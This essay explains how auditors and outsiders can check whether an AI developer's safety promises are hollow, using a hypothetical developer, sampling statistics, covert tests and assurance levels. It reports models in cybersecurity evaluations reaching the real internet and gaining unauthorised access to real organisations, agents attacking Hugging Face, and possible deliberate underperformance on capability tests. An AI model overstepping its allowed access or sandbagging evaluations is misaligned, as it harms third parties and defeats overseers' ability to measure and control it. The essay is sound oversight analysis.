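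At Halden, an auditor could ask the head of safety whether every release passed its tests, or sit in on a release meeting. The auditor could also read the signed forms, but the Center for Audit Quality (2019) warns that a signature by itself provides little or no evidence that a review was effective. The auditor needs to know how the reviewer looked for problems and resolved them. To repeat the procedure, the auditor would rerun the safeguard tests on the released model, apply the pass mark and check whether the result supports the decision.

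Auditors often start with a walkthrough, in which they follow one transaction through the company's systems using the same documents and software as the staff. Halden's auditor could follow one model from its last training checkpoint to its first customer, and ask people at each step what they would have done if a test had failed. Their answers may show whether they have seen the control used, since an engineer who doesn't know who can stop a launch has probably never seen a launch stopped.

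Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how one of the company's own controls failed. In hacking tests, models were told to break into a fictional company's computers and that they had no internet access. The machines were in fact online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner that built the test environment. Models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Neither Anthropic nor its partner knew until July 2026, when OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs.

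Anthropic's staff would have told an auditor in good faith that the machines were offline, and the auditor would have found the same claim in the written instructions. The auditor would probably have found the mistake in minutes by trying to reach an outside website from one of the machines. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring live would have helped.

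Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the way the environment was set up. It had monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It now asks partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and without internet access.

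All of this comes from Anthropic, which has already revised its account. In July the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. It later concluded that the models had also been reckless and had tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

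### How many cases to check

An auditor can rarely repeat every procedure, so the next decision is how many cases to examine. If a control fails in a share p of cases, and the auditor picks n cases at random from a large number, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a control fails in 5% of cases, the chance of finding no failures in a sample of 59 is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, and the chance is even lower if the control fails more often. An auditor who finds no failures in 59 cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Showing that the rate is below a stricter limit requires a much larger sample.

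| Failure rate the auditor wants to rule out | Clean cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on sampling, gives nearly the same example. Finding no failures in 60 cases can support the conclusion that a control fails at most 5% of the time, while finding two or more leaves an unacceptable risk that the rate is higher. A single failure also leaves doubt, because a control that fails 5% of the time would produce no more than one failure in 60 cases about 19% of the time. To allow for one failure with the same confidence, the auditor would need 93 cases.

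A control may have failed a fair number of times even if an auditor finds no failures in a sample. If Halden's staff skip the safeguard tests for 2% of changes, an auditor who checks 59 changes still has a 30% chance of finding nothing wrong.

The arithmetic works only if the auditor chooses the cases at random. Suppose Halden made 900 changes to its products last year and skipped the tests for 90 of them. A random sample of 59 would almost certainly include at least one of the 90. If Halden's staff choose the 59, they can take them all from the 810 changes that were tested. They may do this without meaning to mislead the auditor, because well-documented changes are the easiest to find.

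The list also has to be complete. The PCAOB points out that auditors cannot discover omitted items by sampling recorded ones. Unbilled sales, for example, appear in shipping documents but not in the sales ledger. The first search in Anthropic's own review similarly missed a set of transcripts from machines that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering records for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. The control had failed about six months before anyone noticed. Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

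### Why sampling fails for rare catastrophes

The three incidents Anthropic first disclosed involved six of the 141,006 runs. A random sample of 299 runs would have had about a 1.3% chance of including any of the six, and an auditor would have had to read roughly 55,000 runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A sample can show that a control usually works, but in AI safety a single exception may cause most of the harm.

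Auditors are more likely to find a failure if they test the control instead of looking for the harm it is meant to prevent. One wrong network setting exposes every run on a machine, so misconfigured machines should be much easier to find than the few runs in which a model attacked somebody. An auditor who tested the network connection on each type of machine might have needed only a few dozen checks.

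Past cases can also be a poor guide to future ones. A filter that blocked every dangerous request in a sample of 299 may still fail against a new attack, because attackers look for the one request in a million that works rather than choosing at random. The next model may also behave in ways no earlier one did. An auditor can use sampling to check whether Halden's staff ran the safeguard tests they promised, but people still have to attack the safeguards to find out whether they work.

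### Surprise visits and covert tests

Staff can prepare for a test they expect. English hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations in the weeks when officials measured emergency waits. The PCAOB tells auditors to vary the type, timing and amount of testing from year to year so that companies can't predict it. Halden's auditor might read release forms one year and rerun tests the next, or arrive unannounced and ask for the previous day's test logs within the hour.

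Unannounced inspections don't entirely solve the problem, because people can change their behavior once the inspector arrives. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) studied US hospitals during unannounced inspections by their main accrediting body. Of the Medicare patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the three weeks before and after. This small difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. It suggests that staff worked more carefully under observation and that inspectors therefore saw slightly better care than usual. Records from before the visit avoid this bias, as long as nobody can edit them.

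Inspectors also differ in how many violations they report. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply large companies. Auditors reported fewer violations if they had visited the factory before, if their team was less trained or experienced, if it was all male, or if the factory paid for the audit. Nobody re-inspected the factories to count the actual violations, as engineers did for pollution in the Gujarat experiment, so some of these differences may reflect real conditions. But the finding about repeat visits is a reason to rotate auditors, which will be difficult in AI while so few organisations can do the work.

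In a covert test, an auditor submits a case that staff should reject and checks whether they reject it. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested the government's Energy Star label for efficient products this way. It reported in 2010 that it had invented companies, submitted 20 bogus products and obtained certification for 15, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. Reading the programme's rules or its files on real products might not have exposed the weakness, because those products may well have deserved their labels.

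Halden's release procedure could have the same weakness. If it has approved all of the last 40 requests, the models may have been safe or the reviewers may approve everything. An auditor could submit a request with one safeguard test missing, using a copy of the release system so that nothing reaches customers. One senior executive would know the request was faulty. A single approval would reveal the problem, but a single rejection is weaker evidence that the procedure works, because reviewers who catch only 80% of faulty requests would probably catch the first one. If the auditor submitted ten, those reviewers would have only an 11% chance of catching them all.

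Covert tests take up reviewers' time and can make staff suspicious of colleagues. If the planted faults are too obvious, reviewers learn to recognise the auditor's requests and go back to approving the others without checking them.

### The Justice Department's three questions

US prosecutors face a problem similar to the auditor's when they decide how to treat a company that has broken the law despite having a compliance programme. The Justice Department's Criminal Division has published guidance on this since 2017 (Good, Dunn and Wykowska, 2024, *Key Updates to the DOJs Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*). *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024) directs prosecutors to ask whether the programme is well designed, whether the company applies it "earnestly and in good faith", and whether it works in practice.

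To judge good faith, prosecutors consider whether a compliance programme has enough resources and power to function. This goes a little further than checking that staff follow a procedure. Halden's safety team might follow every step of its testing plan but have only two people for work that needs ten, or no power to delay a launch. An auditor could compare the team's staff and computing budget with what it asked for, and check whether it has ever postponed a launch.

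The guidance applies to companies already facing criminal enforcement, so prosecutors usually know that something went wrong and can work backwards from it. Under its 2026 enforcement policy, the department still expects companies to find and address the root causes of misconduct, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. An AI auditor can work backwards in the same way from smaller failures, such as a filter that somebody left off for a week.

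In *Why Compliance Programs Fail* (2018), Hui Chen, who had advised the Justice Department on compliance, and Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School criticised companies for judging whether their programmes worked by figures such as the share of employees who had completed a training course. Because completion rates only measure attendance, they wanted companies to measure whether the training had changed what employees knew or did.

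Suppose 98% of Halden's engineers complete a course on reporting safety concerns. To measure its effect, Halden could plant a fault in a test environment before the course and a similar one afterwards, and count how many engineers report each. If 12 out of 40 report the first and 13 out of 40 report the second, Halden has no sign that the course worked, even though nearly all its engineers completed it.

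### Auditing a promise about releases

Suppose Halden promises "no release until safeguards pass". The auditor would first have to settle what counts as a release. If only a new model counts, Halden can keep its promise while connecting an old model to new tools, loosening a filter for one customer, or giving thousands of contractors an unfiltered version. Once that is settled, the auditor could sample four kinds of records.

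| Record | Where to get a complete list | What to check | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release decisions | Server logs of every change that reached users, staff or contractors | Whether somebody with the power to refuse approved the change beforehand | A change without approval, or with approval dated after it |
| Test logs | The computing system's record of every test run, including abandoned ones | Whether staff tested the released version against a pass mark set in advance, and whether a rerun gives a similar result | A missing log, an earlier checkpoint or an unreported failing run |
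| Exceptions | Settings for every filter and every customer account | Who allowed the exception, why, and when it should end | An exception that nobody approved or that outlasted its end date |
| Overruled objections | Automated alerts, meeting notes, messages and private interviews | Who overruled the objection, on what evidence, and whether that person was responsible for the launch date | An objection that nobody answered, or a valid alert that somebody dismissed |

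Server logs are a better place to start than the safety team's list of approvals. A change has to reach the servers before customers can use it, but a release that bypassed the safety team would not be on the team's list.

Records of overruled objections may be the most informative, because they come from moments when safety and the launch date conflicted. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use too long. A report that only counted the warnings would have missed this. Objections made only in conversation leave no record, so the auditor has to interview staff who argued against a launch, preferably without their managers in the room.

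Suppose Halden released six models last year and made 900 smaller changes. The auditor should examine all six releases, because there are few of them and one bad release could matter more than everything else. For the smaller changes, the auditor could start with a random sample of 59. But if 20 of the 900 were made in the two weeks before the June launch, when staff had most reason to skip a test, the sample would have about a one-in-four chance of missing all 20. The auditor should therefore check those 20 separately.

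If Halden can't find the test logs for three of the 59 changes, the auditor shouldn't simply replace those changes with three others. Under AS 2315, auditors ordinarily count a case they can't test as a failure. Three failures in 59 would put the best estimate of the failure rate at about 5%, and it could be as high as 13%. The reason the logs are missing also matters, because three lost in a computer fault would be less worrying than three missing from the same manager's launches.

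Under AS 2201, a control can fail occasionally and still be considered effective, because no control works perfectly. But that tolerance suits routine changes better than releasing a model that may be dangerous, where deliberately bypassing the tests once would be serious even if staff had followed the procedure in the other 905 cases.

### AI Assurance Levels

An audit of this kind takes months and requires access that few developers have given. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit know how much it could have detected.

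| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; remote access to several versions of a model and a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and basic failures of safeguards | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed models and any deliberate concealment | Feasible, with pilots completed |
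| AAL-2, moderate | Months; test logs, decision records and interviews across the company | Negligence, selective reporting of results, and differences between policy and practice in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, staff and internal communications about safety | Most concealment and large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring systems themselves, or collusion between several parties | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
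| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; inspection of computing hardware, several independent teams and unannounced visits | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Auditors can't detect most hollow compliance at AAL-1 because they accept most of what the company tells them. They might find that Halden's model is dangerous but not that its staff ignore the release procedure. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor could test Halden's promise. In the proposal's sample conclusion for AAL-2, the auditor repeated the company's evaluations and "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment".

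The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. METR's autumn 2026 assessment of research at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, but METR did not check whether staff had followed the release rules.

*Frontier AI Auditing* roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. Halden would lose far more from the two-week launch delay in the earlier example, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a large developer; access and trained auditors are scarcer. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that test AI models or might sell audits, and would gain if demand grew.

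A company can also limit what an audit finds by refusing access to some records. If a company restricts a financial auditor's work, AS 2201 requires the auditor to decline to give an opinion or withdraw. The AI proposal would have auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company withholds information without adequate justification. If Halden refused to hand over its records of overruled objections, the auditor couldn't rely on the other three kinds of records to report that the release procedure worked.

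Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become "procedural box-ticking" if the standards are too rigid. Halden's weekend quiz would pass such an audit because it has an owner, a date and a signature. If the standards are too loose, companies can shop for a lenient auditor. They propose keeping the goals of an audit stable and letting the methods change as models do. They also call for an oversight body modelled on the PCAOB. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and it could revoke the credentials of auditors who did poor work.

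## Signs of hollow compliance that outsiders can find in data

Halden's auditor can read test logs and question staff, but a journalist or customer can see only what Halden publishes and what its released model does. With about as little access, economists have used reported figures, satellite readings and pupils' answer sheets to find strong signs that cities, counties and teachers were gaming their results.

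### Results that cluster just inside a limit

In the 2000s, China's government judged city officials partly by the number of "blue-sky days", when the local air pollution index stayed below 100. Cities reported their own readings. In the later years, many cities got full marks for air quality if more than 85% of days qualified. A city could therefore lose points for a reading just over the limit, though residents could hardly have noticed the difference between that and a reading just under it.

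Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, looked for manipulation in ten years of daily readings. They used a density test from McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*. An analyst sorts the readings into narrow bins, none of which spans the limit, then fits a smooth line to the bins on each side separately. The test compares the heights of the two lines at the limit:

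θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋, with standard error √[(24/5)·(1/f₊ + 1/f₋)/(n·h)]

Here f₋ and f₊ are the estimated densities of readings just below and just above the limit, n is the number of readings, and h is the width of the band on each side of the limit. Without manipulation, θ should be close to zero. If staff move readings from just above the limit to just below it, θ becomes negative.

In 61 of 111 cities, the number of coarse-particle readings dropped suspiciously just above the limit. About six such cities would be expected by chance alone. Ghanem and Zhang found no such pattern for two other pollutants, which rarely kept a city from recording a blue-sky day.

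Some cities met their targets by temporarily closing factories, which did clean the air. That would make readings bunch somewhere below the limit, but it shouldn't produce a sharp jump, because nobody can control a city's air that precisely. Ghanem and Zhang still call their evidence suggestive. The test also misses some manipulation, such as subtracting the same amount from every reading, and it doesn't measure how many readings are false. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution Data* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) used another method to estimate that Beijing had manipulated between 4% and 16.8% of its reported blue-sky days each year.

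An outsider could apply the density test to the distance between each dangerous-capability score and its threshold, but would have too little data for it to work well. Each Chinese city had up to 3,650 readings. Suppose the outsider finds 40 scores on a 100-point scale, with about 2% of them at each point near the threshold, and uses a band of 10 points on each side. The standard error is then about 1.1, so scores just below the threshold would have to be at least six times as common as scores just above it for the test to flag them. The outsider may not find even 40 comparable scores, since tests change from one model to the next and many thresholds aren't numerical.

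A test that found no manipulation around a cutoff would be weak evidence that none occurred. Fitzgerald (2024) ran 45 manipulation tests on data from 36 published studies, and over 44% of them could not rule out a 50% jump at the cutoff.

A jump can also have an innocent cause. McCrary found a large jump in votes on bills in the US House of Representatives, where far more bills narrowly pass than narrowly fail. Party leaders can count votes beforehand and hold back bills that would lose. A developer that tests a model privately and launches it only if it passes, as its safety framework is supposed to ensure, would produce the same pattern. The pattern would be suspicious only if staff had weakened the test or stopped looking for problems once the model passed.

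### A measure the company does not control

The US Environmental Protection Agency lets many air-quality stations take readings only every sixth day, which roughly halves their cost. It publishes the schedule a year ahead. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) compared monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these stations from 2001 to 2013. He used satellite readings of particles in the air, which local officials could influence only by changing the air.

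The air was 1.6% more polluted on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was over 7% when a county's readings for the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and almost zero when its air had recently been good. On monitored days, local governments were also about 10% more likely to begin a public air-quality warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy.

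Zou checked whether something other than monitoring could explain the six-day cycle. He found no gap around stations that took readings every day. At 490 stations that closed, the gap disappeared afterwards, mainly because the air got worse on the days that used to be monitored. These results didn't require anyone to falsify readings, since the stations correctly measured air that was unusually clean on monitored days.

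For AI, the closest equivalent to the satellite is a public retest of a released model. Suppose Halden reports in its system card that its filter blocks 98% of a published list of attacks. Outsiders then write 400 new attacks, and the filter blocks 90% of them, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Halden may have tuned the filter to the list, or the new attacks may simply be harder.

To find out, outsiders can adapt Zou's comparison with daily stations and run both sets of attacks on models whose developers never reported results on the list and so had little reason to tune for it. If the new attacks succeed more often against those models too, they are probably harder. If only Halden's filter does worse against the new attacks, tuning is the more likely explanation.

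This comparison works less well for AI than for air quality. The satellite took the same measurement every day, but people retesting a model may use different tools from the developer's, and the developer may have updated the model since launch. Outsiders seldom get a copy of the model without safeguards, and some tests are too dangerous to run in public. Zou needed 13 years of data to detect a gap of 1.6%, so a few public retests will reveal only large differences.

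Missing results can also be a sign of hollow compliance. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 US pollution monitors for strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. A reader of system cards could similarly look for tests that a company dropped after reporting them for several models. The company may have dropped a test because it had become too easy, so it helps to check whether the last published score was close to a threshold.

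### Patterns that honest work rarely produces

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for classrooms in Chicago's public schools where teachers or administrators had altered pupils' answers on a yearly multiple-choice test. They had every pupil's answer to every question from 1993 to 2000, covering over 40,000 classroom-years.

Jacob and Levitt combined two signs of cheating. The first was a large rise in a class's scores followed by a small gain or a fall the next year, as would be expected if the pupils hadn't learned the material. The second was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as a block of identical answers from many pupils, or a class that got hard questions right and easy ones wrong. The two signs were only weakly related in most classrooms, but the share of classes with unusual score changes rose sharply among those with the most suspicious answers. From the size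 of that rise, they estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of classrooms a year.

They also tested their method on invented cases. When they assigned pupils to imaginary classrooms at random, they found no sign of cheating. When they simulated a very good teacher who raised the scores of half the class by six questions, the method wrongly flagged the class 2% of the time. When a crude cheat produced the same gain, the method caught it more than half the time. When the cheat changed only three answers for a quarter of the class, the method caught 4% of cases.

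In spring 2002 the school system let them check their suspicions by retesting more than 100 classrooms under controlled conditions a few weeks after the original test. The reading results, in the test's standard score units, were as follows.

| Classrooms | Gain from 2001 to the original 2002 test | Gain from 2001 to the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Likely cheaters | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Large gains but normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |

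The average citywide gain on the original test was 14.3. On the retests, the likely cheaters' classes lost more than half of their gain, while the classes that seemed to have good teachers kept theirs. The school system used the retests to begin disciplinary action against some staff. Without the retests, an honest teacher would have had little defence against a statistical accusation.

A company benefits from a low score on a dangerous-capability test, so an outsider would look for signs of deflated scores, rather than the inflated ones a cheating teacher produces. If Halden's model answers hard questions about pathogens correctly but fails easy ones, it may be refusing some questions or deliberately underperforming. But developers rarely publish answers to individual questions. There are also too few frontier models to establish what is normal, and a pattern of answers that would be very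 strange for a ten-year-old may be normal for a language model.

A regulator could more easily copy the retest by giving the same checkpoint a version of the test with new questions of equal difficulty and comparing the scores.

### Five signs at an AI developer

| Sign | Hollow explanation | Sound explanation | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores fall just below a threshold | Staff weakened the test or moved the pass mark | Some models honestly land there | A rerun with a larger computing budget |
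| Users find a dangerous ability soon after launch | Testers barely looked | Users made far more attempts than any test team could | How much effort the discovery took |
| A public retest disagrees with the system card | Staff tested an old checkpoint or tuned the model to the test | The retesters used other tools or a later version | A joint rerun with the same settings |
| The developer edits its report after launch | Staff removed an awkward result | Staff corrected a mistake | A dated list of every change |
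| Safeguards never delay a launch | Managers ignore the results | Staff fixed problems early, or delays stayed private | Planned launch dates and test records |

Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one of every 100,000 attempts. A team that makes 2,000 attempts has a 98% chance of missing this, while users who make a million attempts will almost certainly find it. Their finding it is little evidence against the team, but it would be strong evidence if a user got the same help on launch day with a plain request.

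A single score just below a threshold is also weak evidence. METR's figure of 1.97 for one of Anthropic's indicators, against a threshold of two, matters mainly because Anthropic wrote in private that it might have crossed the threshold. Edits to reports are ambiguous too. OpenAI's correction of its medical scores for GPT-6 Astra shows that it made a mistake, but a company that never corrects its reports may be making more mistakes.

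The frequency of a company's launch delays takes years to become informative. A careful company that would delay one launch in five still has a 26% chance of completing six launches without a delay. OpenAI's decision in autumn 2026 to delay a newer Astra model over safety concerns is some evidence that its safeguards can delay a launch.

Incidents can show how a company reports bad news as well as how it tests. In the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch et al. (2026) point out that OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. Reports then emerged of other incidents, involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government websites. OpenAI had kept at least one quiet for weeks before outside investigators found it. Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had "not been as fast as we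 would have liked". Slow disclosure makes a company's silence less reassuring, but it doesn't establish that the company tested too little before launch.

### What staff can reveal

An engineer at Halden may know why the model scored 59 when the limit was 60, but whether she can safely tell anyone depends on where she works and what she does there. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary US whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the dangers that worry AI staff are not illegal.

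California's SB 53 goes further by protecting employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers, and by requiring large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. But it covers only staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The law also applies only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. In January 2026 the only such companies publicly known were OpenAI and xAI, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, and only OpenAI met the revenue test for a large developer.

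EU rules also include whistleblower protections, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill, was still a proposal in August 2026. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, think the bill does most of what such a law should, but warn that it could leave out evaluators that developers hire to test their models. Those evaluators may be the first to notice that they are testing the wrong checkpoint.

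A company can have a whistleblower channel that its employees don't know how to use. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which campaigns for better protections, describes an insider at a US frontier company who didn't know its reporting procedures well and felt uncomfortable asking about them. The group suggests quizzing a random sample of employees about their options and rights, with a target of 90% of them being able to answer 80% of the questions. The quiz results would be a better measure than whether the channel exists.

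So far, staff have revealed more about pressure and secrecy than about particular tests. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage. David Robinson, a former safety worker there, criticised its culture in an essay and called for standards like those of the nuclear industry, according to 630 KHOW's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). Such accounts help explain why a test might be superficial, but an auditor would learn more from the date of the test and the name of the checkpoint tested.

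Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers. Korbak had been a contact for one of the outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI denies the allegations and says the three mishandled sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's phrase "breach of trust". Outsiders can't tell who is right without the company's records, but either way the firings could discourage other staff from talking to evaluators.

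Staff reports can be biased in either direction. A recently fired employee has a reason to think badly of the company and may have seen only one team's work. Current employees may own shares, fear for their jobs, or have run the thin tests themselves. Koch and other advocates who publicise these cases also want stronger laws. But a lack of reports doesn't show that the tests are sound. If ten people know about a hollow test and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, there is a 60% chance that nobody will.

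### How far a sign should change a reader's mind

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer's compliance with some promise is hollow. The reader then notices a sign that appears in 60% of hollow cases and 20% of sound ones. Nobody has measured these rates for AI, so all three numbers are assumptions.

Out of 100 such cases, 30 would be hollow, and 18 of those would show the sign. Of the 70 sound cases, 14 would show it. The chance that a case with the sign is hollow is 18 out of 32, or 56%. If a second sign had the same rates and were independent of the first, about 10.8 hollow cases and 2.8 sound ones would show both, which raises the chance to 79%.

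If the reader publicly accused every developer that showed one sign, 44% of the accusations would be false, compared with 21% if the reader required two signs. These figures also depend on the reader's initial estimate of the chance that a developer's compliance is hollow. A reader who started at 10% instead of 30% would reach only 25% after one sign and 50% after two. If the reader looks for the first sign and doesn't find it, the estimate should fall from 30% to 18%.

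Two signs often have a common cause, in which case the second adds much less evidence. If a public retest contradicts Halden's system card, Halden will probably edit the card whether its original work was thin or careful. Suppose that after such a retest, 90% of hollow developers and 80% of sound ones edit their reports. The edit then raises the chance that Halden is hollow only from 56% to 59%. A reader who treated the two signs as independent would have put it at 79%.

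Critics who check for enough signs can also find one at almost any company. If a sound developer had an independent 20% chance of showing each of the five signs in the table, it would have a 67% chance of showing at least one. A critic who publishes only that sign is reporting selectively, as is a developer that reports only its favourable test.

A 56% chance is a good reason for a regulator to ask for Halden's test logs, which would be little trouble for Halden if its work was sound. It isn't enough to justify a fine. Chicago's officials had much stronger statistical evidence against particular classrooms, and they still retested before disciplining anyone.

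### Once developers know the signs

Every sign described here would lose value if regulators announced that they were relying on it. Halden could make its test a little easier to pass, so that the model scored 45 instead of 59. It could postpone one launch by a week and publicise the delay. Suppose hollow developers learned to hide a sign until it appeared in 25% of hollow cases and 20% of sound ones. An observer who had put the chance of hollow compliance at 30% would then raise it to just 35% after seeing the sign.

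People who manipulate data seem to consider the risk of getting caught. Ghanem and Zhang found that suspicious pollution readings were most likely on days with high visibility and little wind, when residents would see no haze to make them doubt a low reading.

Publishing a list of signs could also discourage good behaviour. If journalists treat every edit as an admission of guilt, Halden's staff have a reason to leave errors in the system card. A regulator could avoid this by requiring a public log of changes and treating only unlogged edits as a warning sign.

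Surprise retests are harder to game. Zou found no significant gap around stations that took readings every third day instead of every sixth, which suggests that more frequent checks are also harder to game. If a regulator retests released models at random times with new questions, Halden can't improve its results just for the day of the test. The easiest way to do well may then be to make the safeguards work.
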